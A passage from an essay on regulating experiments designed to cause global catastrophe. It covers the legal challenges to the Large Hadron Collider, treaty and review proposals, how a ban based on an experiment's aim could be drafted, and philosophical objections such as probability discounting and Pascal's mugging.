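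A prosecution would also come only after the attempt, so a government or worried citizen who wanted to prevent it would need an injunction, a court order forbidding the act. According to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), an injunction would be easy to get if CERN explicitly threatened to destroy the Earth on purpose, because a threatened illegal act is grounds for one and crushing the planet into a black hole would involve trespass and battery. But CERN had announced only that it would turn on a machine, so its opponents had to find a law that turning it on would break.

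Walter Wagner, whose letter to a magazine had helped start the Brookhaven scare, sued in San Francisco in 1999 and in New York in 2000. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, recounts that the government pleaded sovereign immunity, which bars suits against it unless it consents. No judge ever examined whether the risk was acceptable. American regulators often act against a private firm over a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but the Department of Energy decides how safe its own accelerators must be.

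In 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider under a law that requires an environmental study before any major federal action. Judge Helen Gillmor wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but she dismissed the case because the American share of the project was too small to count as major federal action. The appeal failed in 2010 because the court required a "credible threat of harm" and held that speculative fear was not enough (Arvidsson 2023, *Safeguarding the Far Future*). The court added that an order against American agencies would not have stopped CERN.

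European courts also rejected challenges to the collider. A Swiss court dismissed a suit because CERN has immunity under its treaty with Switzerland. The European Court of Human Rights refused to intervene in a brief email that gave no reasons. In Germany, a woman tried to make her government use its CERN membership to stop the collider running at full power. The constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), found her complaint inadmissible because she had not substantiated it. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quotes the judges as saying she was "unable to give a coherent account" of how her fears would come true.

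Many of these obstacles would not apply to a private doomsday laboratory. A company lacks the immunity of a treaty organization or a government, and its purpose would make its work illegal, which Wagner could not show in his case. Courts can also act on fairly remote dangers to life. In a 1946 case that Johnson describes, a trial judge had refused to stop a Kentucky coal company from removing pillars in a mine near a railway, because a fatal landslide would have required an unlikely coincidence. The appeal court reversed the decision.

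But courts would still require a credible threat. A citizen who sued to stop a plot with one chance in a trillion of success might lose for the same reason as Wagner, even if the plotters stated their aim openly. A statute banning the experiment could deal with this by letting the government seek an injunction on proof of the aim alone.

### Loeb's treaty and Arvidsson's review

In Scientific American, the astrophysicist Avi Loeb suggests that civilizations agree on a "Planck Collider Treaty", modelled on the 1963 nuclear test ban, to prevent anyone from setting off vacuum decay with particle collisions at the Planck energy. Existing methods would require a collider 10,000 light-years long, but he thinks laser-driven methods might shrink it to the size of the cloud of comets around the solar system. Only civilizations in the Milky Way and its neighbouring galaxies would need to sign, because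 the expansion of the universe will eventually carry all other galaxies out of reach.

The test ban is a sensible model in that a machine that size would be hard to hide and nobody would have to prove its purpose. But a rule about collision energy covers only one way of causing the disaster. Loeb's treaty would not cover Strumia's thousand-boson trigger, in which each boson would have less than a billionth of the Planck energy. A ban based on aim would cover it without anyone having to know the mechanism in advance.

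Enforcement would be hopeless across such distances, because a message to Andromeda and its reply would take about five million years. The proposal makes more sense as a model for governments on Earth, which could agree on limits for accelerators long before anyone could exceed them.

Arvidsson's proposal covers risky research in general and is closer to something a legislature could adopt now. An outside reviewer, such as a court or an international agency, would examine whether an experiment's safety assessment was reliable enough, without estimating the risk or deciding which physicists were right. The reviewer would look for four possible weaknesses, which Arvidsson takes from Johnson's work: a theory that is too new or unsettled, mistakes in the calculations, scientists who are too ready to believe good news, and scientists who have a stake in the answer. If there were reasonable doubts,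 the experiment would have to wait.

Arvidsson applies the idea to an Italian experiment called CUORE, which in 2014 cooled about 400 kilograms of copper to six thousandths of a degree above absolute zero. Nothing that size is known to get so cold in nature, yet nobody seems to have published an assessment of whether this could be catastrophic. Arvidsson thinks a careful assessment would probably have passed his review, since no theory linked cold copper to disaster. The first atomic bomb test might well have failed the review, because no outsider had checked the physicists' work on igniting the atmosphere.

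Like the ban, this approach avoids relying on a tiny probability. But it does so by improving the safety assessment, so a doomsday experiment with an excellent one could go ahead. It also doesn't itself require anyone to write an assessment, and plotters are unlikely to volunteer one. Arvidsson limits the proposal to error and excludes terror, so it is best understood as a companion to the ban, which would cover people trying to cause a catastrophe while the review dealt with colliders and cold copper.

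### Drafting the ban

A determined team would first relabel its work. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then hid a huge weapons programme behind civilian research institutes. When anthrax leaked from a military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed bad meat. The convention has no inspectors who could have checked. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors, and it requires members to declare certain chemicals and facilities.

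A court can reject a project's stated purpose without establishing anyone's private intentions. In 2014 the International Court of Justice considered whether Japan's Antarctic whaling was "for purposes of scientific research", which the whaling convention allows. The judges based their decision on whether the programme's design and operation were reasonable for its stated research, rather than on what Japanese officials privately intended. Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales and produced little science from them, and the court ruled that the permits were not for research. A tribunal could judge a suspicious accelerator in the same way, by examining whether the data its owners say they want would require a thousand bosons to meet at one point.

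The ban could usefully borrow the wording of the Biological Weapons Convention and cover equipment with "no justification" except to start a catastrophic process. The applicant would then have to explain each suspicious feature, and inspectors would not have to prove intent. That burden is reasonable for a licence, though it would be unfair in a murder trial, where the prosecution should have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt. Physicists often build equipment without knowing what they will find, so saying what they hope to measure should be enough of an explanation.

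Freedom of research is another reason to draft the ban narrowly. Germany's constitution protects it, and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights obliges governments to respect it. The ban should exempt theory, publication, and component tests that could not trigger the catastrophe. Without these exemptions, it could stop the work most likely to show whether the danger is real.

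An exemption for simulations should cover only those that would do no harm even if they worked exactly as their designers intended. Simulating vacuum decay on a laptop is harmless, and so is the ring of rubidium atoms that imitates it. But exempting all simulations would also exempt the plan to crash the universe, which consists entirely of running them.

### Secrecy and deterrence

A ban is easiest to enforce against the largest machines. A serious vacuum trigger would be far bigger than any existing accelerator and would need enormous funding and staff, so somebody would notice. Nested simulations could run unnoticed in a rented data centre. Arvidsson describes a draft regulation by another scholar, Kohler, that includes a public registry of research and a portal for anonymous tips. A portal would be cheap, which matters because the most likely violations are also the least dangerous. However,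 it would do little about a programmer working alone.

The ban would also have to cover organizations that are immune from national courts. The Swiss suit against CERN failed because of that immunity, which would also hinder a national law against doomsday experiments. Member states could write the rule into CERN's founding treaty or make it a condition of their funding.

Punishment can't deter these experiments in the usual way, because if one succeeded, nobody would be left to punish those responsible. Johnson points out that the prospect of paying damages after a global disaster is also very unlikely to change anyone's behaviour beforehand. The law therefore has to penalise the attempt.

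The threat of prison can deter even someone who is trying to end the world, if they expect to fail. A physicist who puts the chance of success at one in a trillion should be almost certain of surviving to stand trial, and can't use that estimate to defend the experiment while ignoring the risk of prison.

Sincere believers are harder to deter. Some members of Aum Shinrikyo expected an apocalypse, and the threat of prison didn't stop them. Against people like that, the law has to deter everyone else the project needs. The engineers who build the magnets, the bankers who lend the money and the people who rent out the computers mostly expect the world to continue, so a penalty for knowingly helping would give them a reason to refuse.

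## Objections to regulating very unlikely catastrophes

Several objections to precaution imply that governments should not regulate events this unlikely, in which case even a well-drafted ban would be a mistake. Most of these objections are to rules that weigh a tiny probability against an enormous loss, so they may be weaker against a ban that does not depend on the probability.

### Treating a tiny probability as zero

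The philosopher Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people should treat very small probabilities as zero when they make decisions, whatever the stakes. People already ignore some risks, such as being hit by a meteorite when they go outside. If Monton is right, a regulator might have to treat an attempt to end the world that has one chance in a trillion of succeeding as if it had none.

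*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) gives a counterexample to the common argument that taking small probabilities seriously pays off in the long run. Satan offers to toss a biased coin, and he repeats the offer every fifty years. Tails brings fifty years of torture for everyone, and heads brings an unimaginable number of happy planets. The chance of ever getting heads is tiny, but the prize is so large that accepting always has the higher expected value. Someone who maximizes expected value must therefore keep accepting, which almost certainly leads to a billion years of torture. A ban on one-in-a-trillion attempts has a milder form of this problem, because it would impose a burden every year and would almost certainly never prevent a catastrophe.

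Anyone who discounts small probabilities needs a threshold. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen lists three that people have proposed. The table shows what each would mean for an experiment that might kill all eight billion people alive.

| Threshold | Expected deaths at the threshold | Would it ignore a one-in-a-trillion risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | Yes |
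| Condorcet: 1 in 144,768 | About 55,000 | Yes |
| Monton: 1 in 2 quadrillion | 0.000004 | No |

Buffon, an eighteenth-century naturalist, chose his threshold because it was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a risk that reasonable people ignore. That threshold may be sensible for a risk to one man's life, but a regulator who applied it to a risk to everyone's lives would allow experiments with hundreds of thousands of expected deaths. Monton thinks that people can reasonably choose different thresholds. A plot with a one-in-a-trillion chance of success is still 2,000 times above his own, so his version of the objection would exempt only attempts that are almost certain to fail.

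### What counts as one risk

Anyone who sets a threshold must also decide what counts as a single possibility. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars, from −1 up to some large maximum. If the maximum is 998, there are 1,000 equally likely results and only one loses money, so the game is obviously worth playing. But each result has a probability of 0.1%, so a player who ignored every possibility below 1% would ignore all of them and see no reason to play.

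Disasters can be divided up in the same way. Kosonen points out that the chance of a pandemic ending civilization during a particular hour in 2055 might be below any reasonable threshold. The same is true of every other hour, so someone who considered each hour separately would ignore pandemics altogether. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes a similar point about seat belts. The risk on a single drive is minute, but wearing a belt makes sense because it reduces the risk from a lifetime of driving, which is about 1 in 100.

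A legislature sets a rule for every experiment of a certain kind that anyone might propose, much as a driver decides whether to make a habit of wearing a seat belt. Suppose people make 10,000 independent attempts to end the world, each with one chance in 10 quadrillion of succeeding. Each attempt is below Monton's threshold, but the chance that at least one succeeds is about one in a trillion, well above it. This argument for a ban is weaker if the attempts all depend on the same unknown physics.

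Nobody has found a fully satisfactory way to group risks. Cibinel's *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that any procedure for deciding which small probabilities to ignore will either give verdicts as extreme as those it was meant to prevent or lead to circular preferences, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. "Nicolausian discounting" is another name for probability discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714.

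A more careful version, called tail discounting, ranks possible outcomes from best to worst and ignores only the two extreme ends. According to Kosonen, people who follow it probably wouldn't ignore human extinction if there were a high enough chance of something even worse, such as a future full of suffering. Oddly, this means pessimists about the future would have more reason than optimists to worry about a doomsday machine. In practice, people who follow tail discounting can also end up paying for something they could have kept for free.

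### Small probabilities and small differences

The chance of extinction is already large. Kosonen cites Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Preventing an attempt with a one-in-a-trillion chance of success would reduce that total by about a trillionth. The total would still be large, so a critic of the ban would have to ignore tiny differences in probability as well as tiny probabilities.

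Tarsney (2026) argues that ignoring differences in very unlikely outcomes leads to incoherence. Imagine 1,000 equally likely futures, and a man who would always accept any loss, however large, in just one of them in exchange for one extra day of life in every future. He gives up 1,000 days in the first future to gain a day in all of them, then makes the same trade for each of the other futures. After 1,000 trades, he has gained and lost 1,000 days in every future. He is back where he started, although he considered each trade an improvement.

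Taking every small probability seriously has strange consequences too. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then that one for a hundred years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each trade looks good. After 50,000 trades, she has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies shortly afterwards.

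Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory must either recklessly endorse the final ticket, timidly reject one of the trades even when the prize is vastly better, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. They construct the same puzzle for losses, where timidity means refusing a slightly higher chance of suffering even if the suffering would be far shorter. They think their arguments are especially strong against timidity about losses, the kind that matters to a regulator of dangerous experiments.

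Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, defends fanaticism, the view that any probability, however small, can outweigh a certainty if the stakes are high enough. Wilkinson argues that rejecting this view leads to problems, including that our practical decisions would depend on what we believed about distant events we can't affect. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, answers that fanatics face the most general of these problems too. He compares the situation to classical mechanics, which works well for ordinary objects but fails at extreme speeds and very small masses. Tarsney takes the middle position that rational people may have a range of attitudes to extreme risks, but that the most comprehensive forms of both fanaticism and its opposite are irrational.

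Supporting the ban doesn't require fanaticism. A strict discounter, who treats tiny probabilities as zero, sees no difference between a lottery ticket that cannot win and one with a tiny chance of a prize, though the second is plainly better. Kosonen notes that discounters can avoid this mistake by using tiny probabilities to break ties. Even a discounter should then forbid an experiment designed to cause a catastrophe, if the experiment is worth nothing when it fails and the ban has no downside. But if the ban imposes even the burden of filling out a one-page form, there is no tie to break, and a discounter who treats the risk as zero has to oppose it.

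### Evidence too coarse for the number

Another reason to treat a tiny probability as zero doesn't depend on a threshold. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that our evidence is usually too coarse to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability, and that this can sometimes justify rounding down. Supporters of the ban make almost the same observation when they appeal to model error, but they conclude that nobody should accept an estimate of one in a trillion as a defence.

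The right conclusion depends on whether we have any reason, apart from the estimated probability, to suspect danger. Rounding the probability down to zero is reasonable for an attempt to destroy the universe by clapping, because we have no such reason. But we do have some reason to suspect danger from a competently designed attempt to trigger vacuum decay, and rounding down there would treat a lack of evidence as evidence of safety.

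### Pascal's mugging

A risk-based rule seems to put the regulator in the position of the victim in Pascal's mugging. In this thought experiment, a stranger asks you for a small amount of money and promises, in return, to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in another dimension. Even if you give him only one chance in a quadrillion of telling the truth, the offer is worth 1,000 expected happy days. If you say that the chance is lower still, he can promise more days. Similarly, anyone who could imagine a terrible enough disaster could get almost anything banned without producing evidence.

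The problem is serious once a regulator counts future people. If one billion people lived on Earth at a time for the next billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives. AI Impacts used a range that goes up to about 10⁵⁴. The same one-in-a-trillion risk then looks very different:

| Lives at stake | Expected deaths or lives lost at one in a trillion | Probability at which the expected loss is one life |
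|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (people alive now) | 0.008 | 1 in 8 billion |
| 10¹⁶ | 10,000 | 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| 10⁵⁴ | 10⁴² | 1 in 10⁵⁴ |

At $10 million a life, preventing the attempt is worth $80,000 in the first row and $100 billion in the second. The only difference between the two rows is the regulator's assumption about how many people will live in the distant future, which no physicist can check. In the last row, a speculative story with one chance in 10⁴⁰ of being true would justify almost any regulation.

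Greene reports that people most often respond to his case against simulation probes by comparing it to Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. He argues that three standard objections to the Wager don't apply to his argument. The first is that someone might give God's existence a probability of zero, but a person who was certain that we aren't simulated would have no reason to run a probe. The second is that infinite value may make no sense, but Greene's argument needs only a great finite loss. The third is that other gods might punish people for betting on the wrong one, but this objection depends on the reward being infinite, since any rival god with a nonzero probability would offer an infinite reward too.

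The reply answers the comparison with Pascal's Wager but not the one with Pascal's mugging, which, as Kosonen notes, doesn't involve infinite utilities either. Greene has a better defence, which is that Bostrom's argument gives people a reason to think that we may well be simulated, whereas the stranger in the mugging offers only his word. Greene says that without infinities the dispute becomes an ordinary one about probabilities and values.

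Braddon-Mitchell and Latham deny that precaution can give weight to a danger as remote as a probe making the simulation malfunction. They argue that precaution against such remote dangers would support running the probe as easily as not running it. Similarly, the victim in Pascal's mugging could reason that some other stranger might punish people who pay muggers.

This cancelling works only if the two possibilities are about equally likely, and they aren't for an attempt to crash a simulated universe by running nested simulations. Running out of memory is a normal way for a computer to fail, and the experimenters would be trying to make it happen. We have no comparable reason to think simulators would destroy us for *not* trying to crash their computer.

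Pascal's mugger would have little influence over an aim-based ban, because an imaginary danger can't make useful work illegal unless someone does the work in order to cause the catastrophe. If a stranger announced that tuning forks could destroy the universe, a regulator who multiplied probabilities by stakes might have to consider banning them. An aim-based ban would still let musicians use them, and would at most stop someone from striking one in order to destroy the universe.

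Arguments from enormous stakes can also favor running a catastrophic experiment. Suppose someone argues that vacuum decay would prevent 10⁵⁰ Boltzmann brains from suffering, and that the theory has a one in a trillion chance of being true. A regulator who accepted those figures and maximized expected value might have to help build a device to trigger the decay. The ban would forbid the experiment whatever the figures. Anyone convinced by the argument would see this as a defect, but for everyone else it is one of the better reasons to have a fixed rule.

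### Would the rule spread until it banned physics?

Yudkowsky warns in *Should We Ban Physics?* that a rule against experiments whose safety calculations might be mistaken would have prevented physics and, with it, the Industrial Revolution. But he also tries to make the best case for such a rule. If universes exist with every possible set of physical laws, then some civilizations have surely destroyed themselves by accident, perhaps by mixing the wrong chemicals. He asks whether species survive more often if they ban novel experiments until they can make themselves clever enough to reason without error. He doesn't think the answer is clear.

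One reader of the post proposed cost-benefit arithmetic instead, suggesting that having all future scientific knowledge sooner might be worth a 10% chance of destroying the world, that physics makes up a tenth of that knowledge, and that the Large Hadron Collider would supply a hundredth of the physics. On those figures, it would be right to run the collider if the risk were below 1 in 10,000. With today's population, that would allow up to 800,000 expected deaths. Another reader objected that some knowledge is worth far more than other knowledge. A risk-based rule can therefore lead to banning physics or to permitting a very dangerous machine, depending on numbers that people more or less make up.

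The aim condition keeps the ban from extending to ordinary physics experiments, at least in principle. However much doubts about a collider's safety calculation raise the estimated risk, they don't change what the designers were trying to do. The weak point is the clause about people who start a process they know would grow into a catastrophe. If officials read "know" as "ought to suspect", the clause would cover every experiment with an uncertain safety case, including those in physics. A statute should therefore require actual knowledge.

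The reasons for a rule can also apply to activities the rule does not cover. If supporters persuade a legislature that one chance in a trillion is unacceptable because models can be wrong, somebody will reasonably ask why particle colliders are still licensed. A supporter who relies mainly on model error needs a separate risk assessment to answer, and that assessment may not justify the licence. A supporter who relies on the banned experiment's lack of value can answer that a collider produces data even when nothing goes wrong.

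Restrictions on dangerous experiments don't always expand. Biologists lifted much of their moratorium on recombinant DNA research within about a year. Governments agreed to extend the ban on nuclear tests to underground explosions, but they did so by negotiating a new treaty. A ban on experiments designed to cause a catastrophe could also expand, but people would probably notice.

### Precaution against precaution

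The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), objects to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which tell governments to regulate whenever there is a possible risk, even without proof. He argues that these versions forbid both regulating and doing nothing, because regulation creates risks too. For example, restricting nuclear power can lead to more burning of coal, and delaying a drug until it has passed more safety tests leaves some patients untreated. In his view, people think the principle gives useful advice only because they notice some dangers and overlook others.

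Part of his explanation is what he calls probability neglect. When an outcome is frightening enough, people think about how bad it would be and forget to consider how likely it is. This criticism applies directly to the aim-based ban, which disregards probability by design.

Neglecting probability is a mistake when it makes people overlook a drawback or a larger danger. Someone who drives across the country because they are afraid of plane crashes has chosen the riskier journey. With an experiment designed to trigger vacuum decay, nearly all the risk comes from trying it rather than from banning it. A failed attempt might reveal some principle that later saved civilization, but so might almost anything else the physicists could do with the money, including experiments with no destructive aim.

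Sunstein defends a narrower principle for catastrophes. When regulators can't assign probabilities to the worst outcomes, he thinks it can make sense to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. They must still consider the precaution's burdens and whether it creates serious dangers of its own. The principle fits a competent attempt to trigger vacuum decay well, because allowing the attempt could destroy everything, while forbidding it would at worst waste some money and lose a little knowledge.

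An opponent can reply that the principle doesn't apply because physicists have estimated the probability at one in a trillion. The disagreement then returns to whether that estimate deserves any trust. The opponent is right about hopeless attempts. Everyone knows, for example, that clapping won't destroy the universe, so no uncertainty justifies reasoning from the worst case.

### Attention, fear and publicity

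A critic could accept all of these replies and still argue that the ban would do more harm than good. If fear of the law led even one physicist to give up a year of useful research, the loss could easily exceed the $80,000 saved by preventing a one-in-a-trillion attempt.

Fear of publicity has already kept some physicists out of the vacuum decay survey by Stone and colleagues. Before the survey, the team discussed the risk of misreporting with several physicists and decided that it was low, but the paper still stated that the findings had no bearing on the safety of any existing or planned facility. The survey doesn't show how common the fear is, because the paper doesn't give reasons for most of the 85 who didn't take part. But if some physicists won't answer anonymous questions about vacuum decay, more might avoid the subject once a law connected it with mass murder.

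That would be unfortunate, because research is the safest way to find out whether the danger is real. Six of the 20 respondents thought experts disagreed partly because the subject had received too little attention. A legal exemption for theory would protect physicists from prosecution but not from sensational publicity. The ring of rubidium atoms attracted a headline about destroying the universe even without a ban.

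A ban could do harm by alarming the public, even if no research suffers. People tend to assume that governments ban things because they are dangerous, so a law against ending the universe might persuade many of them that somebody was close to doing it. Politicians who passed the ban might feel that they had dealt with dangerous science and lose interest in careless laboratories, which are far more likely to kill people.

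The law might also give someone the idea of attempting a catastrophe. In a 1999 memo that a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that the group had noticed chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easy they were to make. That risk is a good reason not to publicize methods for making a pandemic. It matters less for vacuum decay, because magazines have already described the idea and nobody can build a serious trigger. An amateur could afford to attempt nested simulations, but the attempt would probably have no effect.

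Careful drafting would reduce most of these drawbacks. The law could refer to experiments designed to kill most people, without mentioning the vacuum, simulations or any other method. Adding the ban as a clause in existing funding and licensing conditions would also attract little attention outside the laboratories.

### Which objections reach the ban

Pascal's mugging and the possible extension to physics experiments are serious objections to risk-based rules for remote catastrophes. These rules multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss, so a small change in an unverifiable assumption can make them forbid almost everything or permit almost anything. A ban based on an experiment's aim avoids both objections because it uses neither the probability nor the size of the loss. Sunstein's objection that precaution leads to paralysis does not apply either, since giving up an attempt to cause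 a catastrophe creates no comparable danger.

Cost is an objection to the ban, and it makes probability discounting an objection too. People who ignore probabilities below some threshold could accept a free ban as a tie-breaker, but they would reject one that cost anything if the chance of catastrophe were below that threshold. People who don't discount can accept some cost, but not much more than $80,000 for each prevented attempt with a one-in-a-trillion chance of success, unless they distrust the estimate or count future generations. Distrusting the estimate is reasonable for a competent attempt to trigger vacuum decay. Counting future generations would justify spending much more, but it would also make them vulnerable to Pascal's mugging again. No spending on enforcement is justified for an attempt that everyone knows to be hopeless.
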